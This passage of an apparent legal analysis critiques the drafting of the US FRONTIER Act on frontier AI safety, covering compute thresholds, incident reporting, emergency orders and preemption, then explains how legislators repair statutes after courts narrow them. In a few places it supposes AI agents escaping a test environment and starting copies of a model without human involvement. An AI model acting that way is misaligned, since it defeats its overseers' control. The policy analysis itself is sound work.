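The newer model performs as though it had received about 2.4 times as much training as the older one, but its developer doesn't have to report to anyone. If methods kept improving threefold each year, then to keep covering the same level of ability, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two.

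The bill doesn't let the agency lower its thresholds. The agency "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, and every two years it must consider whether "an increase is warranted". Yet the same subsection requires the agency to set each threshold where it will cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. Meeting those criteria would often require lowering a threshold. If the agency tried to do so, it would probably lose in court, because a court would treat the specific word "increase" as the limit of its power.

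This is the reverse of the appliance standards described earlier, which an agency may tighten but not weaken. The sponsors may have wanted to assure small companies that no official could bring them under the law later. But the revenue and spending tests already exempt small companies from the expensive duties, so the agency could safely be allowed to "raise the computing threshold, or lower it to no less than 10²⁵ operations". A limit on increases would also help, because an administration that disliked the law could otherwise try to raise the threshold until the law covered almost nobody.

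### Companies that could stay out of the upper tiers

A developer reaches the large tier only if it passes both the spending test and the revenue test. A laboratory that spends $8 billion of its investors' money but sells nothing fails the revenue test, so it doesn't have to write a safety framework. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, defended the bill for tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments", which supports the spending test but not the revenue test. A simpler fix would be to drop the revenue test. Replacing "both" with "either" would go too far, because it would cover any frontier developer with $50 million in sales.

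The bill adds the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates to its own, which should stop a company from hiding a laboratory in a subsidiary. But it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its laboratory directly. A company with $200 billion in sales could put its AI work in a directly owned subsidiary with no customers, and the subsidiary would not meet even the $50 million test. A judge might call that result absurd, but the bill should avoid the question by copying federal securities rules, which cover control "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries".

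### Catastrophic risk and reportable incidents

The definition of catastrophic risk uses the same casualty and damage figures as California's law. It also restores the "single incident" requirement that the June draft had dropped, so the argument about a series of smaller attacks applies again.

A model can create such a risk by giving help with a weapon when that help is "not publicly available". If a rival has already released a model that gives the same help to anyone who downloads it, a developer could argue that its own model adds nothing that the public lacks. The argument is stronger because a separate exclusion in the definition covers information that people can find in "a source other than a foundation model". Congress evidently knew how to disregard what other models offer and did not do so here. One dangerous release could therefore loosen the rules for every later model. Repeating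 the phrase "from a source other than a foundation model" in the weapons clause would prevent this.

The bill's list of critical safety incidents is better than California's. Developers must report theft of model weights and loss of control even if no one is hurt. They have 72 hours to report after they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, down from 15 days in the June draft. The duty doesn't depend on the word "deploy", which the bill defines to exclude internal use and outside testing. In the invented case, the company would therefore have to report its escaped agents if a court accepted that it had lost control of them. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", and it leaves "unauthorized access" open to the argument about an employee with a valid login, so the wording suggested earlier for both would still be useful.

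### "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation"

Licensed verifiers must judge whether very large developers' mitigation is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, a fifth of the benefits, even if the developer takes no precautions, so the developer could argue that doing nothing is acceptable. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, but the developer could still refuse to install it. The standard becomes weaker as a model's expected benefits grow.

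The comparison of totals is the more natural reading, though a stricter verifier could stress the words "adequate to ensure", since nobody can ensure that a forecast of benefits will come true. A test of each further precaution would work better than either reading: "Mitigation is acceptable when no further measure is available whose cost is reasonable in relation to the catastrophic risk it would remove."

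The bill also never requires a developer to meet the standard. A very large developer must hire a verifier, give it access and describe the corrective action it "has taken or intends to take". If the verifier still thinks the risk is unacceptable, it can report that opinion, and it must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary. The penalties apply only to the procedural duties. The agency must issue rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears in a list about licensing verifiers, and a developer would argue that it concerns only them. Sponsors who want an enforceable duty have to write one, for example: "A very large frontier developer shall complete the corrective actions that its verifier recommends, unless the Under Secretary excuses it in writing."

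### Rules that developers could ignore

The bill's regulator is a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan calls the post's rulemaking power "narrow" in its summary, and section 3 lists particular subjects for rules and grants no general power to carry out the Act. One of the stronger items requires the Under Secretary to set criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, the kind of express delegation that courts still respect after *Loper Bright*. "Loss of control" and "imminent" are not on the list, so judges would interpret them independently.

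The most important regulation would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. According to the summary, frameworks must conform to them, but the bill has no such words. Section 4(a) lists what a framework must contain, mostly "information relating to how" the developer handles various risks, and doesn't mention the regulations. The fine of up to $1 million a day applies to a developer that "violates this section", meaning section 4. A developer could publish everything in section 4(a), ignore a regulation that demanded stronger security, and argue that it hadn't violated section 4.

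Courts might infer that the section 3(b) requirements are binding, because Congress is unlikely to order an official to write requirements that bind nobody. Two short additions would make that inference unnecessary. Section 4(a) should require each framework to meet "the minimum requirements issued under section 3(b)", and the penalty clause should cover anyone who violates "this section or a regulation issued under section 3".

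### References that point to the wrong place

Section 2 numbers its 22 definitions (1) to (22), but other parts of the bill refer to them by letter. An earlier version probably used letters, since the letters match the order of the definitions. For example, (l) is the twelfth letter and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition. Other references in the bill also look wrong.

| Provision | What it refers to | What it probably means | What could go wrong |
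|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2(11), frontier developer | Subsection (l) | Paragraph (12) | Little, because paragraph (12) contains the threshold anyway |
| Section 3(d), criteria for modifications | Subsections (p) and (t) of section 2 | Paragraphs (16) and (20) | A challenge to the agency's power to set the criteria |
| Section 3(f), changes to thresholds | Subsections (k), (l), (o) and (v) of section 2 | Paragraphs (11), (12), (15) and (22) | A challenge to any new threshold |
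| Section 3(f)(2), effects the agency must consider | Entities subject to sections 5 and 6 | Sections 4 and 5 | A claim that the agency considered the wrong companies |
| Section 5(p)(2), fines for developers | Subsection (k), on how states opt in to receive reports | Subsection (l), on keeping records | No fine under section 5 for destroying assessment records |

Courts correct obvious drafting errors. In *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously disregarded misplaced quotation marks that would have implied the repeal of a banking law. The Court is less willing to correct an error when the text makes sense as written. In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), Congress had apparently dropped by mistake a reference to attorneys from a bankruptcy provision, and the Court applied the text without it.

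A court would probably read the lettered references as intended, because section 2 has no subsections they could refer to. The error in the list of fines is more dangerous, because subsection (k) exists and a judge would have to add a penalty that Congress never wrote. The list also omits subsection (n), which entitles federal officials to see unredacted assessments. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction under section 5, but that can't recover records a company has destroyed.

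### An office created in one line

The bill creates the post of Under Secretary in paragraph (21) of its definitions. The paragraph's only other substantive provision is that the Secretary "shall appoint" the holder. No section establishes an office, provides staff, or specifies who acts when the post is vacant.

Under the Constitution, Congress must establish federal offices by law. The president appoints the most senior officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the head of a department appoint "inferior" ones. A company facing a fine could argue that a line in a list of definitions doesn't establish an office, or that someone who writes national rules for AI is too powerful for the Secretary to appoint alone.

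The second argument would probably fail. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the experts who decide which preventive treatments insurers must cover are inferior officers, because the health secretary can dismiss them at will and review their recommendations. The Commerce Secretary could presumably dismiss the Under Secretary too, but the bill has no provision for review. A separate section would fix this: "There is in the Department of Commerce an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, supervises and may remove, and whose decisions the Secretary may review." Sponsors who want a more independent regulator could choose Senate confirmation, but vacancies would last longer.

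Funding is a more practical problem. The Under Secretary must charge large developers fees "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection". "Sufficient" is a good choice, since the word helped save the telephone subsidy fund in *Consumers' Research*. But "this subsection" covers only registration, so the fees would pay for keeping a list of companies, and the bill authorises no money for reading incident reports, writing regulations or licensing verifiers. A long-standing federal statute also requires officials to pay what they collect into the Treasury and lets them spend it only if Congress gives permission, which the bill doesn't do. The bill should extend the fees to "this Act" and make them "available to the Under Secretary until spent".

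A president who opposed the law could delay or even suspend much of it by leaving the Under Secretary's post vacant. Developers must send incident reports through a mechanism that the Under Secretary has 180 days to set up, and the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one. Even a willing agency would struggle to meet the law's deadlines, since three sets of regulations are due within 180 days and the Government Accountability Office found that regulations usually take about four years.

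Default rules would protect both duties. Until the mechanism exists, developers could report "in writing to the Secretary". If nobody has licensed a verifier within two years, the independent auditor that section 4(c) already requires could perform the assessments.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 gives the Secretary of Commerce power to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The power is explicit and time-limited, so the major questions doctrine should pose little danger. The fines are also fairly safe from *Jarkesy*, because the Attorney General has to sue for them.

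The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers any catastrophic risk that exists today, so the word "imminent" adds nothing. A court would probably resist giving an official that much power and apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent", requiring disaster to be hours or days away. The Secretary might then be unable to act against a model that criminals had just stolen but not yet used. The bill could instead define the term as "a catastrophic risk that could cause harm before an ordinary lawsuit could prevent it".

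A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from receiving the request to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. A final order can begin only while the provisional order is in force. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings.

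If the developer waits until day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order with a full written finding. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the bill forbids a second provisional order on substantially the same facts. A short illness or a computer failure could therefore end the restrictions on a dangerous model. A better text would let the court extend a provisional order once, for up to 15 days, when the Secretary shows good cause.

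The required findings also give the Secretary a reason not to publish methods for judging such risks. If the Secretary has published them, a technical assessment must apply them before any final finding, which gives a court one more step to check. The August ruling for Anthropic suggests that judges will enforce steps like these closely. Congress should require the Secretary to publish the methods by a fixed date and allow departures from them with written reasons.

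### Courts and other federal powers

Only the federal district court in Washington may review an emergency order. This prevents developers from choosing a friendly judge elsewhere and should produce consistent rulings. The court may set aside a final order if it is arbitrary or "otherwise not in accordance with law". When the court tests whether an order is arbitrary, it gives the Secretary some deference on facts and predictions. Under the second test, after *Loper Bright*, the judge decides what "imminent" means.

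No court may review a provisional order until a final order follows, except on certain constitutional claims. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, a company could lose 45 days of business without any ordinary review. The exception covers a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. It doesn't clearly cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech, the type of claim on which Anthropic won in California. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court required very clear wording before it would read a statute to bar constitutional claims. A judge would therefore probably stretch the exception to cover such a claim, and might weaken the rest of the restriction too. Adding "or that an order does so" to the exception would give judges less reason to do either.

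Another clause makes section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Sokhansanj, writing about the June draft, criticised an earlier federal intervention that relied on improvised legal authority and gave the affected company no due process. Exclusivity only partly answers that concern, because an official could describe the same restriction as a supply-chain or export measure and argue that it rests on a different "ground".

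The clause could also hurt the government. It applies to any action with the "effect" of "conditioning" a model's deployment, so a developer could invoke it against a military contract that demanded extra safeguards. The exclusive clause concerns only imminent dangers, so if a court rejected an emergency order because the danger was not imminent, officials could in theory turn to another statute. But they would have trouble explaining why they had just called the danger imminent. The bill should exempt government purchasing, export controls and criminal investigations by name, and bar officials from using any of them as a substitute for an emergency order.

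### Preemption without a federal replacement

Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the section is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

California would argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new", because they have applied since January 2026 and would be older than the federal Act. Developers would answer that the word "enforce" shows Congress meant to cover existing laws too, and that "new" means additional to the federal duties. The developers probably have the better argument, but the case could take years. If the sponsors mean to displace the three statutes, they should replace "new" with "whether enacted before or after this Act".

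The clause now covers training disclosures only where they relate to catastrophic risk, so California's AB 2013 would probably survive, although Trahan's office expected the June draft to displace it. But the June draft's three-year limit is gone, so preemption would be permanent. Critics had objected even to the three-year version. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by Roll Call, praised the June draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its preemption of state law.

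Preemption would also begin immediately, but the federal framework duty would start a year after enactment and the verifier duty later still. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' statements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, one supporter asks that state laws remain in place until the federal replacements are ready.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. Members of the public, presumably including a developer's employees, could report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary. But employees would have no similar way to report a false safety framework, and the bill doesn't prohibit a company from firing them for reporting. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, since section 9 covers reports "by a developer", not by its employees. A sentence preserving those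 protections would remove the doubt.

The bill has no severability clause, but federal courts normally save what they can of a statute anyway. Suppose a court strikes down the duty to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, for reasons like those in the California climate case, and leaves the rest of the Act standing. Section 9 would still stop the states from requiring the same assessments, because it applies based on the subject of a state law, whether or not a federal duty exists. Nobody could then require the assessments. Adding an ordinary severability clause would make this outcome more likely.

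The same thing would happen if a court merely narrowed a federal duty. With the values used earlier, a federal duty has about a 64% chance of being in force after ten years, and a state duty about 67%. If both existed and the risks were independent, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one survived. The actual benefit of having both is smaller, because an argument that succeeded against one would often succeed against the other, but preemption removes that benefit entirely.

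One sentence could connect the two: "Subsection (b) applies only while a duty under section 4 or 5 is in force, and only to the developers, models and events which that duty covers." A state law would then apply again wherever a court had cut back the federal one. Peters and Trahan might object that this would allow different state rules for models below the federal threshold, which is part of what they want to prevent. They could keep only the first half of the sentence, which would still avoid a gap when the Act begins or a court strikes down a duty.

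### The proposals of November 2026

Pressure to change the bill grew after the attack on Hugging Face. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported in August that Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and to add language on containing models. The July text requires large developers to describe how they protect their weights from theft, but it does not require them to stop a model from escaping a test environment.

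On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Even if a summary announces a change of policy, such as a power to lower the threshold, the bill's wording may not achieve it. The July summary described safety frameworks as bound by the agency's minimum requirements, but the bill contained no such link. Reviewers should treat every weakness above as unfixed until they can compare the new text with the old.

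The same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the outline of a separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline has no operative wording for a court to narrow, so it fixes none of the FRONTIER Act's defects. It may still give Congress a second bipartisan bill in which to fix them.

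H.R. 9925 will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to introduce a new bill, which would give them a chance to correct the text before any company has a reason to sue over it.

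## Writing the repair after a court has narrowed the rule

A sponsor who missed a defect before enactment gets another chance after a court has ruled, but judges will interpret the repair too. The work goes best in this order:

1. Establish exactly what the court held.
2. Decide whether to reject its reasoning or only its result.
3. Replace the words that decided the case.
4. Name the decision in the text of the statute.
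5. Search for the same words in other provisions.
6. State which past and pending events the change covers.

The Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009 is a useful model because it is only three pages long and courts have had almost 18 years to test it.

### The Ledbetter ruling and the Act that reversed it

Lilly Ledbetter worked at a Goodyear tyre plant in Alabama from 1979 to 1998. The Intercept's *Congress Has the Power to Override Supreme Court Rulings. Here's How* reports that her final monthly pay was $3,727, and that even the worst-paid man in the same job earned hundreds of dollars more. She sued under Title VII, which gives workers 180 days to file a charge of discrimination, or 300 days in some states. A jury found in her favour. But in May 2007 five Supreme Court justices held that she had filed too late, because the filing period began with each discriminatory pay decision and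 the smaller paychecks that followed did not restart it.

An earlier override that was too narrow helped produce this result. In *Lorance v. AT&T Technologies* (1989), the Supreme Court set a similarly strict deadline for women who challenged a seniority system. Congress overrode *Lorance* in 1991, but only for seniority systems. Christiansen and Eskridge point out that the *Ledbetter* majority still relied on *Lorance* and treated the narrow override as confirmation that the strict deadline applied to everything else.

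The House passed a bill to reverse *Ledbetter* within about two months, but a Senate filibuster stopped it in 2008. It became law in January 2009, after an election brought a new president and a larger Senate majority. Under the *Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009* (U.S. Congress, 2009), a violation occurs when an employer adopts a discriminatory pay decision, when a worker becomes subject to it, and each time the employer pays the worker under it. In the Act's findings, Congress named the 2007 ruling and called it "contrary to the intent of Congress". The Act makes the same change to the laws on age and disability discrimination. It also has limits that probably made it easier to pass, such as a two-year cap on back pay and a finding that leaves the treatment of pensions unchanged.

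### Working out what to reject

The drafter should write down the holding in one sentence and then list the court's reasons separately. In the invented ruling on "deployed", *Doe Labs v. Agency*, the court held that a developer need not report an incident involving a model that no customer could use. It gave three reasons: the ordinary meaning of "deployed", the phrase "deployed to users" in section 8, and the lack of any mention of internal testing. It did not decide whether the duty covers outside testers or training runs. If the court had also ruled that the incident was not "serious", Doe Labs would win the same case again after a repair that changed only "deployed".

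Widiss advises Congress to address the court's main rationale, not just the facts to which the court applied it. Congress addressed only the facts when it repaired *Lorance* in 1991. However, courts often give several reasons. Rebutting each of them clutters the statute, but a legislature that rebuts only some may seem to accept the rest. For *Doe Labs*, it would be enough to reject the idea that reporting depends on who can use a model, since all three of the court's reasons supported that idea.

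When the sponsors have the votes to change only the result, they should draft an explicit exception so that everybody knows what the compromise was.

### How courts limited the Ledbetter Act

The 2009 Act repaired the filing deadline for "discrimination in compensation", and courts have not extended the repair beyond those words. Emmanuel Noel, a Black Haitian aircraft worker, complained in 2005 that Boeing had promoted two white colleagues over him in 2003. He argued that every smaller paycheck since then had restarted the deadline. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *Noel v. The Boeing Company* (Fuentes, 2010), holding that he had complained about a promotion, not about his pay, and that the Act does not cover promotions. The Act also mentions any "other practice", but the judges read this as a practice that contributes to unequal pay, such as a biased performance review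 used to set a salary. In support, they cited the Act's findings, which describe the problem as wage discrimination.

A year later, another appeals court went further in *Almond v. Unified School District #501* (Gorsuch, 2011). Two school employees in Kansas kept their higher pay for two years before it fell, and did not file age discrimination charges until 2006. According to Education Week (2011), the judges said the Act did not bring about the "near total revolution" that the men claimed. Gorsuch, who now sits on the Supreme Court, read "discrimination in compensation" to mean "unequal pay for equal work".

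These rulings are defensible. Most job decisions eventually affect pay, so the workers' reading would have removed the deadline from nearly all of them. A worker also usually learns quickly of a lost promotion, while unequal pay can stay hidden for years. But the outcome was foreseeable. Widiss noted in 2009, citing an earlier comment by Kathryn Eidmann, that a repair limited to pay would probably leave *Ledbetter* in force in other contexts, so a sponsor who wanted to address more than unequal pay needed to write a broader repair.

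Judges can also agree on a narrow reading of a repair. Christiansen and Eskridge found that for 99% of the overrides they could assess, courts settled on a common reading within about ten years. That figure is much more encouraging than Barnes's, but it does not measure how broad the common reading was.

### New words, the case name and the neighbouring provisions

A drafter can redefine the disputed word or remove it. Widiss favours redefinition because it signals that the old text has a new meaning, and suggests stating expressly that any list of examples is illustrative. Removing the word leaves courts less text to apply the old ruling to. Removal is safer for a reporting duty that never needed to mention deployment.

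Naming the decision in the statute helps lawyers as well as judges. Widiss told The Intercept that legal research services are especially likely to miss an override if the statute does not name the overridden case. The finding should describe the court's error in general terms, because judges can use a narrow finding to limit the repair, as *Noel* shows. The preamble should avoid the word "expanding", which courts held against the 1991 Act.

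The next step is to search other laws for the same words, which Congress neglected to do before *Gross* and *Nassar*. Congress has sometimes done better. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination in federally funded programmes, did not clearly let people sue states in federal court. Congress responded in 1986 by removing the states' immunity under that Act and three similar ones. It also included "any other Federal statute" against discrimination by recipients of federal money, which covered laws that it had not thought to list.

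Christiansen and Eskridge suggest that the Congressional Research Service could look for affected provisions and the drafting offices could then write the amendments. They also propose a general law telling courts not to assume that different wording in different statutes must have different meanings. A single repair can include a narrower version of that law by stating that the amendment implies nothing about provisions it leaves unchanged. This removes an argument against extending the repair to those provisions, though it doesn't itself extend the repair.

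### Past and pending events

Courts presume that a new statute does not change the legal consequences of past conduct. The main case is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). A co-worker had sexually harassed Barbara Landgraf at a factory in Texas, but the law at the time gave her no right to damages. Congress created that right in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, while her appeal was pending. The Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that she could not use it, and set out a test:

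1. If Congress has expressly stated which events the statute covers, the court follows that statement.
2. If it has not, the court asks whether the statute would take away rights that a party had when it acted, increase its liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions. If so, the court presumes that the statute does not apply to those events.

Even when Congress overrides a ruling to restore what it thinks the law always was, the override applies to past events only if Congress says so clearly. The Supreme Court held this in *Rivers v. Roadway Express*, decided the same day by the same vote. Roadway had dismissed two Black mechanics in 1986, and they sued under an 1866 statute that guarantees equal rights in contracts. In 1989 the Court held in another case that this statute did not cover dismissals. Congress overrode that ruling in 1991, but the mechanics still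 lost. The justices reasoned that a court's interpretation states what a statute has meant since its enactment, so on the 1989 reading the firings had never violated the 1866 statute. The 1991 Act lacked the express language on past cases that had been in the bill President Bush vetoed in 1990.

The drafters of the Ledbetter Act avoided this problem. The Act takes effect "as if enacted on May 28, 2007", the day before the ruling, and covers all claims pending on or after that date. A school district in Arkansas later argued that *Ledbetter* still defined the law for the period before that day. Education Week (2015) reports that a federal judge rejected the argument because Congress had meant to nullify the ruling and restore the earlier law. A drafter can avoid such a dispute by making the repair effective from the date of the original statute.

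Congress cannot reopen a case that has ended. After a 1991 ruling shortened the deadline for securities fraud suits, Congress told courts to reinstate suits they had already dismissed as late. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court struck that instruction down because it undid final judgments. Lilly Ledbetter never recovered her lost pay from Goodyear, although Congress later overrode the ruling against her.

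Applying the repair retroactively is also harder to justify for a reporting duty than for equal pay. Goodyear's conduct would have been unlawful under either reading, and only the deadline was in dispute. A developer that didn't report incidents after *Doe Labs* did what a court had said was allowed. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, and a judge might treat a large civil fine as punishment. The sponsor can still recover most of the lost information by requiring developers to report the old incidents now, without penalising them for not reporting earlier.

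### Two repairs of the reporting duty

The original duty covers any serious safety incident involving a frontier model that the developer "has deployed". Suppose also that section 6 requires security measures for "deployed" models. A hurried sponsor might write this:

> To expand incident reporting, section 5 is amended by inserting "or that its employees have used" after "deployed". This amendment takes effect on 1 January.

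The amendment reverses the result in *Doe Labs* but accepts its reasoning. By listing employees' use as something additional to deployment, Congress would confirm that "deployed" does not include it. A better version needs four parts:

> **Finding.** In *Doe Labs v. Agency*, the court limited section 5 to models that customers can use. That holding and its reasoning are contrary to the intent of Congress. The duty to report does not depend on who can use a model.
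>
> **Duty.** Section 5 is amended to read: "A developer shall report to the Agency, within 15 days of discovery, any serious safety incident involving a frontier model that it has developed or is developing, whether or not the model has been deployed, and whoever or whatever is running it."
>
> **Other provisions.** In section 6, "deployed" includes any use or testing, inside or outside the developer's organisation. These amendments imply nothing about the meaning of "deployed" in any provision they do not mention.
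>
> **Past incidents.** The amended section 5 applies to every incident since the original Act took effect. If a developer knew of an incident before this amendment and had not reported it, the developer shall report it within 90 days of enactment and faces no penalty for the earlier failure to report.

| Later dispute | Likely reading of the poor repair | Likely reading of the better repair |
|---|---|---|
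| Employees test an unreleased model | Covered | Covered |
| An outside firm tests it | Not covered, because Congress added only employees | Covered |
| Software agents start a copy without any employee's involvement | Doubtful, because no employee "used" it | Covered by "whatever is running it" |
| The incident happens during training | Doubtful | Covered by "is developing" |
| A thief copies an unreleased model, and the agency cites the security duty in section 6 | Section 6 keeps the customers-only meaning | Section 6 covers the model |
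| The incident happened a year before the repair | Not covered | Report due within 90 days, with no penalty for the delay |

The better repair leaves section 8 unchanged because "deployed to users" is the right phrase there if the section requires developers to give users a safety notice.

Developers' lawyers could still argue about what "serious" and "incident" mean. The longer text would also be harder to pass because, as Christiansen and Eskridge warn, broad repairs need larger coalitions. If the sponsor has to make concessions, the new duty should be the last thing they give up. They could shorten the finding to one sentence that names the case.

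### What the agency can do in the meantime

An agency that has lost in court can sometimes reach the same conduct through another word in the statute. Federal law adds years to a drug offender's sentence if he "uses or carries" a gun. In *Bailey v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a dealer with a gun in his car boot was not using it. Prosecutors began charging such defendants with carrying instead, and the Court accepted this in 1998. Congress added possession to the statute later that year.

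Christiansen and Eskridge call this a workaround, as opposed to an administrative override, in which the agency changes the legal point itself. In 2014 they thought agencies could do more of both to make up for Congress's inactivity. For legal support they relied mainly on the 2005 *Brand X* decision, which let an agency replace a court's reading of a statute with its own unless the court had found the text unambiguous.

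Agencies have lost that support, because *Brand X* depended on *Chevron*, which *Loper Bright* overruled. An agency can no longer adopt another reading once the Supreme Court has stated what a statute means. Administrative overrides were risky even before *Loper Bright*. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to spare small sources of greenhouse gases by raising the permit threshold from 100 or 250 tons a year to at least 75,000. Christiansen and Eskridge doubted that this would survive, and the Supreme Court rejected it a few weeks after their article appeared.

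After *Doe Labs*, the AI agency could therefore not reissue its definition of "deployed", unless the Act had expressly given it power to define the word. It would still have some options:

- **Appeal, or enforce elsewhere.** A ruling by one appeals court does not bind the others. This helps less if the court has set aside the regulation itself, since that usually ends its effect everywhere.
- **Use another power in the Act.** If the agency may inspect security records, it can ask for logs of internal incidents during an inspection. It should connect each request to security, or a court may see the inspections as the rejected duty under another name.
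- **Ask for voluntary reports.** The leading developers are few enough for an official to telephone each of them. They can refuse, and the one with the worst incident has most reason to.
- **Keep a record of what goes unreported.** A list of harmful incidents that the ruling exempted would help the sponsors of a repair.

### Proposals to make repairs faster

Christiansen and Eskridge propose letting the Supreme Court refer a problem to Congress. If six justices certified an issue, and a committee then approved a bill on it, the bill would get a prompt vote without a filibuster. Both houses and the president would still have to agree. One objection is that judges would be setting Congress's agenda. Christiansen and Eskridge reply that committees could ignore the referral, and that requiring six votes would keep out merely partisan matters.

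The second answer is weaker now than in 2014, because Republican presidents have appointed six of the current justices. The threshold would also block many of the repairs that safety duties need. *Ledbetter*, *Vance* and *Gross* were all 5–4 decisions, so two justices from the majority would have had to join the dissenters in asking for help. Certification would work better for old statutes that the justices apply reluctantly.

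Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Catherine Cortez Masto, both Democrats, proposed a bill to speed up congressional review of Supreme Court decisions without involving the justices. Fix the Court's *FTC Endorses Bill to Hasten Congressional Review of SCOTUS Decisions* (2022) explains that they modelled it on the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress a quick way to cancel regulations. The first version died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Supreme Court Review Act of 2022* (2022). Whitehouse introduced a new version with nine cosponsors in September 2024, the *Supreme Court Review Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), which lapsed when that Congress ended.

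Under the U.S. Senate bill of 2024, a member would have to introduce a resolution within ten session days of a Supreme Court decision. If the committee did not act within 30 session days, the minority leader could bring the resolution to the floor. Debate could last no more than ten hours, and a simple majority could pass it.

These rules would make careful drafting harder. Ten session days is a short time to work out what a court held and find every related provision. The presiding officer, when deciding whether a provision is germane, would have to consider whether it amends a statute that the court's opinion never mentioned. This would discourage drafters from looking for the same words in other statutes, and sixty senators would have to agree to waive the restriction. The bill also covers only Supreme Court decisions, although most narrow readings of an AI duty would come from lower courts.

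In *The Supreme Court Review Act*, Bruhl (2023) sees value in prompting Congress to respond, but argues that the bill would destabilise the filibuster. Supporters of AI duties have another reason for caution, because the fast-track procedure would apply to every Supreme Court decision on a federal statute, including one that upheld a broad duty. A hostile majority in Congress with a friendly president could then cut that duty back within months. The procedure would not have saved Ledbetter much time. Most senators supported her bill in 2008, but President Bush's advisers had threatened a veto.

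An essay published by the Harvard Law Review suggests a fast track for resolutions that authorise agency rules and interpretations. Congress can already cancel a regulation by simple majority, but approving one normally takes sixty votes in the Senate. The fast track would suit *Doe Labs* better than the Whitehouse bill, because the agency has already written the text that Congress would approve.

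None of these procedures helps when legislators cannot agree on what the new text should say. Roll Call reports that bipartisan groups spent nearly a decade introducing bills to loosen a series of Supreme Court limits on what people can patent, all of which stalled. The sponsor of an AI duty can save time even without a fast track. The Intercept suggests attaching overrides to bills that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. An agency that expects to lose a case can draft the repair and check the list of related provisions before the court rules.
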